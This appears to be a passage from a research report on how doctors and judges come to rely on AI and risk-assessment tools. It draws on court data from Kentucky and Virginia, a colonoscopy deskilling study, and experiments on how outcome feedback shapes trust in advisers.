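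Every group soon settled on one name. At that point, confederates of the researchers began typing a different name and stuck to it until the game ended. Their success depended on how many of them there were:

| Confederates' share of the group | Other players using the new name at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (five groups, the largest share being 21%) | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
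| 31% | 100% |

In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

To explain the jump, Centola and colleagues used a model in which a player types whichever name she has seen most often in her last dozen or so rounds. This rule correctly predicted about 80 percent of players' choices. At first, only the confederates use the new name. If they make up 15 percent of the group, the chance that a player has seen it in at least 7 of her last 12 rounds is about 1 in 1,500. If they make up 25 percent, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches makes the new name more common for everyone else. Below the tipping point, about 24 percent in the model, the few players who switch soon return to the old name. Above it, they lead others to switch faster than they themselves switch back.

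The 25 percent figure depends on the game. In the model, the critical share is a little over 10 percent if players remember 4 rounds and about 40 percent if they remember 100. It falls below 10 percent if players value the new name twice as much as the old one. Centola and colleagues warn against treating 25 percent as a universal value.

The experiment also did not test whether the change would last. The confederates kept typing the new name until the end, so nobody knows what the other players would have done if the confederates had left or gone back to the old name.

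### Why judging a tool differs from agreeing on a name

No name in the game was better than any other, so a player's only reason to choose one was that others were using it. A doctor also gains something by working the way her colleagues do, such as easier handovers or a better defence if a case goes wrong. But the software's answer about whether her patient has pneumonia is right or wrong regardless of what her colleagues do, and she can check it against the X-ray, the symptoms and later the radiologist's report.

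A small extension of the game shows how much this matters. Let m be what the doctor gains by acting as a colleague does, and u the share of her colleagues who defer to the software. Let d be the advantage she sees in reading the film carefully whatever others do, after subtracting the effort. Deferring is better for her when

m × u > m × (1 − u) + d

which is the same as

u > 1/2 + d/(2m)

In the naming game d is zero, so a player switches once more than half of her partners use the new name. If d is half as large as m, the doctor defers only when more than three-quarters of her colleagues do. If d is as large as m or larger, she won't defer even if all her colleagues do. But if she finds careful reading more trouble than it is worth, d is negative, and she may defer when only a minority of her colleagues do.

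Nobody has measured d or m in clinicians or judges, but the inequality suggests where to look for tipping. Convention largely determines which tool a department uses and whether doctors quote its score at handover. It has less influence on whether doctors accept a particular answer, at least where they soon find out whether the answer was right. Judges can't find out whether the advice was right about the defendants they detain, so their colleagues' practice may influence them more.

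### No recorded case of a hospital or court tipping

No known published study has recorded a hospital, court or firm switching abruptly to general deference to AI. Surveys such as the one of federal judges measure use at a single moment, and records of how often staff open a tool don't show whether they check its answers. Abrupt switches could therefore have happened without anyone noticing.

A sudden rise in use would not by itself show a tipping point. Suppose 10 percent of a department's doctors use a new tool, and the odds of use (users divided by non-users) triple every month. In four months the odds go from 1/9 to 9, which means 90 percent of the doctors use it. This would look like a jump on a chart covering several years, but each doctor might have decided alone after a few good experiences. An order from management could produce an even steeper rise.

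Researchers could tell these explanations apart by following many similar departments:

| | Tipping point | Steep but ordinary adoption | Management order |
|---|---|---|---|
| When departments change | At different times, as each passes its own threshold | Soon after each gets the tool | Together, on the date of the order |
| Departments that start slightly apart | Can end far apart | End at similar levels | End at similar levels |
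| After the original conditions return | Deference can persist | Deference falls back | Deference falls back unless habits have formed |

The last row is the most informative but requires a hospital to undo a change deliberately. Suppose a software update makes it slower to open a patient's earlier X-rays, and the share of AI answers that doctors check against them falls from 60 to 20 percent. The hospital then reverses the update. If checking returns to 60 percent everywhere, doctors were responding only to the effort involved. If it returns to 60 percent in departments where some doctors had kept checking, but stays near 20 percent where almost everyone had stopped, social pressure is a likely reason.

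Even this result would need careful interpretation, because doctors who had stopped looking at earlier films might have become worse at reading them. Deference can therefore persist without a tipping point. To detect either lasting deference or a tipping point, the hospital would need a record of what doctors checked in each case and the dates of every update and instruction.

### Judges who returned to their old habits

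The longest records of how professionals respond to automated advice come from American courts, and they show its influence fading. Kentucky had used some form of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, but a 2011 law made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* used data on more than a million criminal cases to examine the law's effects.

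The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, and by more among defendants whom the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

The early effect was also smaller than the 13-point figure implies. Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of defendants released at all, presumably because many of those spared bail would have paid it and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose, which may have given judges a reason to follow the advice less. A comparison over several years in one state can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the kinds of cases reaching the courts.

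Kentucky's experience is close to the opposite of hysteresis. The legal requirement stayed, and the behaviour went most of the way back.

Virginia adopted risk assessment for sentencing statewide in 2002 to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders who scored just above or below the low-risk cutoff. These offenders were nearly alike, but only those below the cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative to incarceration. Those who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

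The tool had some influence, but judges often rejected its advice. Fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative got one. Low-risk offenders got shorter sentences and high-risk offenders got longer ones, and as in the Dane County trial, the opposite changes cancelled out, so overall incarceration stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

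Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that judges did not find them useful. This is plausible, and the judges may have been right, because the Virginia tool scored only 0.58 on the standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is a coin toss. A more complex model that the researchers built with much more information about each offender reached only 0.59.

### Whom the Virginia judges treated differently

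The Virginia judges' overrides followed a pattern. In an appendix to the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac compare the sentences of people who had the same risk score. Their estimates, converted here from logarithms to percentages, are as follows:

| Defendants | Difference in sentence, same risk score | Difference after further adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% longer | 13% longer |
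| Young | 25% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Female | 17% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 4% shorter (not significant) | 7% shorter |

The adjustments cover the sentence recommended by the state's guidelines, differences between judges, and a second estimate of risk. They account for about half of the gap for Black defendants but hardly any of the gap for young ones. The remaining racial gap is consistent with bias, although case details missing from the data could also contribute to it.

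Defendants' youth best explains why the tool had so little effect. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the tool gave young defendants high scores. But judges have long been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance with the tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentence length by 53 percent. The actual relative increases were 4 percentage points and 12 percent.

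The comparison of overrides covers fiscal years 2003 and 2004, soon after the tool was introduced, so the judges were already departing from it in favour of young defendants at the start. Their later loss of interest in the scores looks more like the weakening of an influence that was never strong than the end of a period of deference. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend more studies that track overrides over time, which researchers would need to learn whether other tools follow the same course.

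### Errors that outlast the AI

Experiments have found that AI can continue to influence people after they stop receiving its advice. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people without medical expertise sort images in a simulated diagnostic task. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors, and they kept making the same errors when they later did the task without help.

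The participants may have learned the wrong rule from the AI's answers, because they had no training that would have helped them see it was mistaken. An experienced radiologist can check a misleading pattern against thousands of earlier cases, but a resident who trains with the software from her first week has far fewer to draw on. The experiments also tested people soon after they had used the AI, so they don't show whether the errors would have lasted for months.

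A later series of experiments by Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, *How human–AI feedback loops alter human emotional, perceptual and social judgements*, is more a related test than a replication. In one task, participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an answer from an AI with an exaggerated bias. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's response also became more biased. The AI was still part of the task, so the result shows that its bias affected people's own judgments but not how long the effect would last without the AI.

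The Kentucky and Virginia studies tracked the influence of a tool that judges still had, while Vicente and Matute looked at what people did once the tool was gone. A professional could come to ignore a tool's advice in most cases and still make a few mistakes she learned from it.

### Colonoscopy without AI after a period with it

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), is the best-known study of experienced doctors and concerns a possible loss of skill. It covered four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the doctor had AI.

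The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
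|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts searched less carefully when it was off.

The last row of the table complicates this explanation, because even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of examinations than they had before it arrived. If the software helped at all, something else must have lowered detection in the second period. The doctors may have lost enough skill to outweigh the software's help, or fewer of the patients may have had adenomas. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have had less time to search during each one.

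The study could not separate these causes because it compared two periods and every centre introduced AI. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline would deepen, or whether the doctors would recover after a few weeks without the software. A stronger study would give AI to a random half of the doctors for several months, then compare the two halves while all of them worked without it.

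The Polish doctors may have become worse at working without the AI, but the study doesn't show that they deferred to it. Still, a loss of skill gives a doctor a better reason to defer later. In the 100-case X-ray example, the doctor alone was right in 70 cases, and the AI was right in 25 of their 35 disagreements, or 71 percent. Suppose that, from lack of practice, she now gets wrong one in ten of the cases she used to get right, both where the AI agreed with her and where it didn't. She is then right in 63 cases, and the AI is right in 31 of 40 disagreements, or 78 percent. If she follows the AI more often as a result, she will get even less practice.

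de Jong cites a 2025 literature review that raises concerns about lost skill across several clinical specialities. He also points out that most of the few studies of repeated AI use have followed whether people rely on the AI appropriately, and not whether they can still reason without it. In one exception, a study of chess players who received feedback from AI, whether players improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to engage with the feedback. If the same is true of doctors, two colleagues could use the same tool for the same number of years and differ in how much skill they keep.

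### Doctors who change hospital

A doctor's habits also depend on where she works. Some US regions treat heart attack patients much more intensively than others, even when the patients appear similar. In *The Evolution of Physician Practice Styles* (2018), David Molitor studied cardiologists who moved between regions. For every percentage point of difference between the two regions' rates of intensive treatment, the cardiologists' own rate moved 0.6 to 0.8 points toward the new region's in the first year, with no further change after that.

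If a cardiologist moved from a region where 40 percent of patients receive a procedure to one where 60 percent do, her own rate would rise by 12 to 16 percentage points within a year and then stay there. What she had learned or preferred before the move accounts for the other 4 to 8 points of the gap between the regions.

This change lasts, but more in the place than in the individual doctor. If reliance on AI worked the same way, a hospital could keep up a habit of deference for years despite staff turnover, because new arrivals would soon adopt it. A doctor who left for a hospital where colleagues checked the software would mostly adopt their practice. Deference might therefore look easy to reverse in a survey that followed individual doctors, but persistent in one that followed hospitals.

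The comparison is limited because Molitor's estimate combines the effects of a new region's equipment, staffing and referral routes with those of its doctors' opinions. A cardiologist can't perform a procedure often at a hospital that lacks the facilities for it, whatever her colleagues think. The same may be true of AI, since a hospital decides which software its doctors can use.

### What could explain both fading and persistence

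The results probably differ partly because some people had stronger habits before the tool arrived. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia had set bail and passed sentences for years, and they held firm views about matters such as youth that differed from the tools' advice. Vicente and Matute's participants had no habits in the task. If so, the same software should have a more lasting effect on trainees than on their supervisors. A hospital could test this by withdrawing the software from both groups for a month.

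Old habits can't explain the Polish result, because those doctors were highly experienced. Lost practice may matter more. A judge who receives a risk score still reads the file and makes the decision herself, so she keeps practicing the judgment she would need without the score. Software that marks polyps on the screen does part of the searching, which the doctor must do alone when it is off. Tools that take over a step of the work may therefore have more lasting effects than tools that only add information.

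A tool's place in the workflow also affects how much effort it takes to ignore. A judge can glance at a score and move on, but a doctor in the Singapore clinic has to act to depart from the software's default. Reliance could therefore continue out of convenience after trust had faded. Putting a recommendation into official paperwork is not enough to make judges follow it, however. Virginia built its scores into the sentencing guidelines, and judges still rejected most of the recommendations for alternatives to incarceration.

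Whether a rule lasts or erodes may depend most on enforcement. Judges in Kentucky had to consider the risk assessment, but they could decide against it. Stevenson and Doleac argue that risk assessment is unlikely to achieve reform effectively unless judges face a meaningful penalty for departing from its recommendations. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, similarly conclude that the way courts have introduced these tools has limited what the tools could achieve.

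A tool can also last because it protects the people who use it. Virginia had a second tool, used for sex offenders, which could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges politically. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

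Enforcement has a drawback that the other explanations don't. A penalty for overriding a tool would discourage overrides that correct its errors as well as those that add new ones, so agreement would stay high whether the tool was right or wrong. It would also hide whether anyone still trusted the tool. To test this, a state could require judges in a randomly chosen half of its counties to give a written reason for every override, drop the requirement after two years, and keep counting overrides. If overrides returned to their old level within months, that would mean the requirement had been producing the agreement. If they stayed low, that would mean the judges had formed a habit or come to trust the tool, and the state would need to check whether their decisions had improved.

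## What feedback on outcomes does to trust

Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a decision. Courts and hospitals need it to learn whether decisions have improved, and professionals need it to see whether the AI's advice was right. Professionals who don't get it still form an opinion of the AI, largely from how often it agrees with them.

### Judging an adviser by agreement

Agreement is a reasonable guide to an adviser's quality if the two parties make their mistakes independently. If a doctor is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and the software in a share *b*, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

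agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A doctor who is right 70 percent of the time will agree in 62 percent of cases with software that is right 80 percent of the time, and in 54 percent of cases with software that is right 60 percent of the time. A 20-point gap in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point gap in agreement. A doctor who was right only half the time would agree equally often with good and bad software, so she could not tell them apart by how often she agreed with them.

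She can learn more by giving extra weight to the cases she is sure about. Suppose she is certain, and correct, in 40 of 100 cases and guesses in the other 60. In those 40, the software is wrong whenever it disagrees with her, so its agreement rate is also its accuracy. The weakness of this method is that the cases she is sure about tend to be easy, and she most needs help with the hard ones.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people learn about advisers in this way. Their 46 participants judged which of two briefly flashed boxes contained more dots. The difficulty was adjusted so that each person would be right about 71 percent of the time. After each answer, participants heard from one of four virtual advisers and could then revise their answer. Two advisers were right 80 percent of the time and the other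 two 60 percent. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

Accurate advisers had more influence in both groups, and feedback did not significantly change this. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, participants who were never told which answers were right learned something about their advisers' accuracy.

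### Undeserved trust from shared errors

The advisers in that experiment made their mistakes independently of the participants, but software may make the same mistakes as the people it advises. A program trained on doctors' past readings may repeat their errors, and a risk score based on the same facts a judge uses may be wrong about the same defendants.

In a second experiment, with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung separated agreement from accuracy. The table shows how they designed the four advisers, based on ten rounds in which a participant would be right seven times and wrong three.

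| Adviser | Agrees when the participant is right (of 7) | Corrects the participant's errors (of 3) | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 | 1.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 | 2.5 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 60% |

The advisers in the middle two rows behave identically when the participant is right, but when the participant is wrong, one corrects most of the errors and the other repeats most of them. To a participant without feedback, every correction looks like a mistake by the adviser, so the more useful adviser seems worse.

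Participants without feedback rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, regardless of accuracy. Accurate advisers had slightly more influence on these participants' answers, but agreement had a larger effect. Among participants with feedback, accuracy affected ratings much more than agreement did. They still rated advisers who agreed with them more often somewhat higher, although the feedback showed that those advisers were no more accurate.

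A third experiment compared three advisers who were equally accurate, agreed with participants equally often, and differed only in when they agreed. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019) report in a preprint of the same paper that participants without feedback gave the highest ratings to an adviser who tended to agree when they were already confident, though that adviser's lead over one of the other two was not significant. Participants with feedback rated the same adviser lowest and preferred one who tended to support their correct answers when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful.

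A doctor's confident mistakes are especially damaging because they also distort her trust in AI advice. If she is sure that a shadow on an X-ray is harmless when it isn't, she will think less of software that flags it and more of software that misses it. She will keep both opinions of the software if nobody follows up the patient.

### How a network can split without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated a network whose members repeatedly judged whether an event was of type A or type B. Half of the members began with the belief that A was more common, and half with the belief that B was. The two groups were equally accurate on average. Each member started with the same trust in everyone, 0.5, and updated it after consulting someone:

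new trust = old trust + 0.1 × (result − old trust)

With feedback, a member's trust in a colleague changes according to whether the colleague was right. Without it, she has to estimate whether the colleague was right from her confidence in her own answer. If she is 80 percent sure of her answer and the colleague disagrees, she gives the colleague a 20 percent chance of being right, so her trust falls from 0.5 to 0.47. If the colleague agrees, her trust rises to 0.53.

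When feedback was rare and the evidence was weak, members came to trust people who shared their initial belief more than people who didn't. This distrust grew out of disagreement alone, whereas Bu and colleagues decided in advance who distrusted whom in their model of students.

The split could also preserve the mistaken beliefs that caused it. In another simulation, members could revise their beliefs about how common A and B were. With feedback after every decision, both groups soon learned that A and B were equally common. But when members chose whom to consult according to trust, their biases could persist even with feedback on 80 percent of decisions. With feedback on fewer than 40 percent, some groups became more extreme. Members who consulted people at random tended to approach the truth even without feedback.

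The simulated members judged one another rather than an AI, but doctors in a hospital could divide over an AI tool in a similar way. Doctors who already expect pneumonia will agree more often with software that leans toward diagnosing it, so they will think well of the software. If they mainly consult colleagues who also agree with it, they will hear little to change their minds. The simulation suggests that discussing cases with randomly chosen colleagues could help, though nobody has tested this with real doctors and software.

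### AI advisers with a track record

Jones and colleagues ran similar tests with real conversations. In their first experiment, 123 students each discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

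In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the student's first answer. It persuaded 95 percent of students if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80 percent if it had been right in half of them, and 61 percent if it had been wrong in all four. One likely reason most students still followed an assistant that had always misled them is that they had felt very unsure about the fifth question.

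Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how often participants followed its advice. According to the paper's abstract, participants who got feedback followed helpful assistants 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found no overall learning when participants received AI recommendations but no explicit feedback.

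These results seem to contradict the first dot experiment, in which people learned without feedback. The likely explanation is that Jones's students could not judge the assistant by whether it agreed with them. They got only 49 percent of the initial two-option questions right, no better than guessing. The assistant also agreed with each student in exactly two of the first four conversations, regardless of its accuracy. A doctor in her own specialty can learn more from agreement than these students could, but she may be close to guessing in the cases where she most wants advice.

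Even with feedback, the students did no better on the last question. They were right 51 percent of the time before the conversation and 47 percent after it. They couldn't have decided from the assistant's record whether to believe it, because the assistant was right on that question for about half the students in every group. They had to judge the argument, and false claims persuaded them about as often as true ones. People can therefore learn from feedback how much to trust an AI in general without learning to recognise its mistakes.

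### Doctors who saw every outcome

Doctors can misjudge an AI even when they learn every outcome immediately. For *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 doctors online for two experiments. After removing those who failed attention checks, they had 105 doctors in the first, with an average of about 13 years of experience, and 118 in the second, with an average of about 11.

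Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

The labels were false. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers used the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct rating.

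| | Patients who got the drug | Doctors' rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, doctors gave the drug more often to patients labeled "high sensitivity" and rated it as more effective for them. In the second, they also believed that a useless drug worked. Following the labels would have harmed real patients. In the first experiment, the average doctor withheld an effective drug from about 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients, and about 7 more of them would have recovered with it.

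### How following a label changes the evidence

The doctors' own decisions affected what they could learn. The published averages imply that a typical doctor would have seen roughly the following:

| | Treated patients | Of these, recovered | Untreated patients | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, "high sensitivity" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Experiment 1, "low sensitivity" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
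| Experiment 2, "high sensitivity" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Experiment 2, "low sensitivity" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the others. More of the first group recovered only because the doctor had given more of them the drug, but if she looked only at the number of recoveries, she would think the AI had classified the patients well. To test the labels, she needed to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but following the labels left her with only about three untreated "high sensitivity" patients.

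This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the drug had no effect and about 21 patients recovered in each group. Doctors may have paid most attention to patients who took the drug and got better. There were about 16 of these in one group and 8 in the other. In both experiments, the average rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Doctors would give that rating if they ignored the untreated patients, although we can't tell from averages how any individual doctor reasoned.

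The differences between doctors fit this account. In both experiments, doctors who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients rated the drug as more effective for them (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57). However, doctors who already thought the drug was working would have had reason to use it more.

In the first experiment, the doctors rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who gave it lower ratings were not significantly less likely to follow its labels.

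The experiments exaggerate how much a label would influence doctors in practice, because doctors also know the patient's history, symptoms and test results. Following the AI's labels was sensible at first, since the disease was unknown and participants had no reason to doubt the AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from reasonable deference. They also relied on participants to report their own profession and did not say whether anyone had validated the AI.

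The experiments also do not show that AI labels are especially persuasive, because no group of doctors saw labels from a human expert. In an earlier study, the same team found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification that it did not explicitly present as an AI's. Doctors might respond similarly to any label that seems authoritative.

### When feedback lowers trust

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in their 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

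The two results may differ because the forecasting errors were easier to see than the labeling errors. People can tell that a forecast was wrong as soon as they learn the true figure. No single case can clearly show that a drug-sensitivity label is false, because some "high sensitivity" patients would fail to recover even if the labels were accurate. A doctor can discover the error only by comparing recovery rates across many patients. Professionals may therefore overreact to an AI's occasional obvious mistakes and overlook a consistent bias.

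Losing trust in an AI after an error is sometimes justified. Jones and colleagues found that people tended to rely heavily on AI from the start and relied on it less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When the assistant was always wrong, relying on it less was the right response. Whether a person should rely less on an AI depends on whether she would do better alone.

A doctor can't compare the AI's accuracy with her own if she hears only about the AI's mistakes. In the 100-case X-ray example, the AI makes 15 errors and the doctor, working alone, makes 30. If her clinic told her only about the AI's 15 errors, she might rely on her own judgment even though it is less accurate. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* suggests that future experiments compare feedback on the AI's accuracy with feedback on both its recommendation and the person's own initial judgment.

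Feedback can also improve people's own judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which lay people learned immediately whether each prediction was right and predicted reoffending fairly well. People were considerably less accurate in studies without immediate feedback. Courts can't provide feedback this quickly, and a judge may wait months to learn whether even one defendant returned.

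### Why judges see only some outcomes

A judge never learns what the defendants she detains would have done if released. This problem, known as selective labels, can make a risk score look better or worse than it is.

Suppose a score rates 100 defendants as high risk, and 40 of them would be arrested if released. The judge detains 80 and releases the 20 who seem safest to her, and 4 of those 20 are arrested. She sees an arrest rate of 20 percent, half the rate if all 100 were released. She may conclude that the score exaggerates the risk, even if it is accurate and the rate she sees is lower because she chose well whom to release.

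A researcher would make a similar mistake by assuming that the 80 detained defendants would also have had a 20 percent arrest rate. Their true rate is 45 percent (36 of 80). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that judges may detain people because of facts missing from the data, so released and detained defendants with the same score may not be alike.

Judges also get one-sided feedback. A release that ends in a new crime may attract publicity, but nobody finds out when a detention was unnecessary. A judge who learned only from visible mistakes would become harsher over time. She would also have reason to blame the score for lenient recommendations but never for harsh ones. This imbalance might be part of why risk assessment lost influence in Kentucky.

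Even the recorded outcomes are imperfect. Arrest records miss unreported crimes and depend on how heavily the police patrol an area, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in studies that use missed court dates. Sentencing is harder to evaluate than bail because judges also consider punishment and deterrence, so a sentence can't be judged only by whether the person reoffends. For AI that helps with legal research, there may be no later event that shows whether its answer was correct.

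Researchers can recover some of the missing information by combining many judges' cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined bail judges who could legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Because the court assigned cases at random, Kleinberg's team could estimate many of the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues later did. Kleinberg's team had to make assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

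Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. They were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. Simulations suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent, or detention by up to 41.9 percent. A judge could hardly have discovered this pattern of releases from her own cases, because she never sees most of the relevant outcomes.

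### Why doctors lose track of outcomes

Doctors also may not learn what happened to a patient. Someone sent home after a "normal" X-ray may go to another hospital when she gets worse, or her illness may take months to show. Treatment can make it hard to tell whether the software was right. If a patient recovers on antibiotics after the software flags pneumonia, she may have had pneumonia or a virus that would have cleared up by itself.

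Doctors at the Singapore clinic get better feedback than most, because a radiologist reads every film. But the feedback is another expert's opinion rather than the patient's outcome. If the radiologist and the software tend to miss the same abnormalities, the reports will make the software look more accurate than it is.

Missing outcomes do the most harm when errors are more likely than successes to come to light, or less likely. For example, an AI advises on 500 patients and is right about 450 of them. The clinic eventually learns what happened to 100, one in five:

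| Which outcomes the clinic learns | AI was right | AI was wrong | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A representative fifth | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Patients harmed by errors often return | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Patients harmed by errors go elsewhere | 95 | 5 | 95% |

Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't fix the second or third row. The clinic would only become more certain of the wrong figure. It would do better to choose fewer patients at random and find out what happened to each one.

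### How many outcomes it takes

Even if the outcomes a doctor sees are representative, one doctor needs a long time to judge an AI. Suppose a developer claims that its software is right 90 percent of the time, but the true figure is 80 percent. In ten cases, the software would make two errors on average instead of one. The doctor could easily miss that difference, because the software would still have a 38 percent chance of making one error or none.

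The usual formula gives the number of known outcomes needed to test the claim:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim to 5 percent. The 0.842 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting that the software is less accurate than claimed. Software that is right 90 percent of the time would make about 7 errors in 69 cases, and software that is right 80 percent of the time would make about 14.

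If a doctor learns the outcome in only one case in five, she needs about 345 cases. Ten doctors who combined their results would need about 35 each. The table shows how long this would take if each doctor handled two relevant X-rays a week, about the average at the Singapore clinic.

| | One doctor alone | Ten doctors who combine results |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome known | 69 cases (8 months) | 7 cases each (1 month) |
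| One outcome in five known | 345 cases (more than 3 years) | 35 cases each (4 months) |

The developer could easily update the software within three years, and the doctor's early cases would then concern a version she no longer used.

A doctor deciding whether to defer also needs to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with her. In the 100-case example, they disagree in 35 cases, and the AI is right in 25 of them, or 71 percent. By the same formula, she would need about 32 disagreements with known outcomes to show that the AI is right in more than half of them. That would take roughly 91 cases if she learned every outcome, and more than 450 if she learned one in five. She would need even more cases to find out whether the AI does better on some kinds of patient than on others.

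### Personal experience and pooled audits

Ten doctors could combine what they know by talking, but only if they gave each doctor's experience equal weight. Say each has seen 7 outcomes, 70 in total. In DeGroot's averaging model, the group's shared opinion is worth this many outcomes:

effective number of outcomes = outcomes per doctor / sum of the squared influence weights

If each of the ten doctors has a weight of 0.1, the squares of the weights add up to 0.1 and the group's opinion reflects all 70 outcomes. If one chief has a weight of 0.83, as in the earlier example of a radiology department, and the other nine share the rest equally, the squares add up to about 0.69. The group's opinion then reflects the equivalent of only about 10 outcomes, little more than the chief's own 7.

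In a pooled audit, a hospital would count every case once, whoever handled it. For each case, it would record the clinician's first answer, the AI's advice, the final decision and what happened to the patient. It could then calculate how often the AI was right, how often it was right when it disagreed with the clinician, and whether clinicians had accepted the right advice. Automatic records would also include cases that doctors might prefer not to mention, such as those where they followed wrong advice.

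In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, the doctors' combined results could have shown that the drug worked equally well in "high sensitivity" and "low sensitivity" patients. Each doctor left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, but the 105 doctors together left about 337. About 20 percent of those patients would have recovered, the same rate as in the "low sensitivity" group.

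Real records would be harder to interpret. The computer set each fictitious patient's recovery regardless of their other characteristics. In a hospital, doctors who go against an AI's label usually have a reason, so the patients they leave untreated may be healthier or frailer than the rest. An audit would have to account for such differences, or the hospital could randomly vary whether doctors see the label, as the Dane County and Utah trials did with risk scores.

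Individual feedback still has advantages. It arrives while the doctor remembers the case, and it may show her what kind of mistake the software makes, such as reading an old scar as a new infection. An audit that reports only an average could miss that pattern. But a single memorable error may affect her trust far more than it should, and the audit would show her how rare such errors are.

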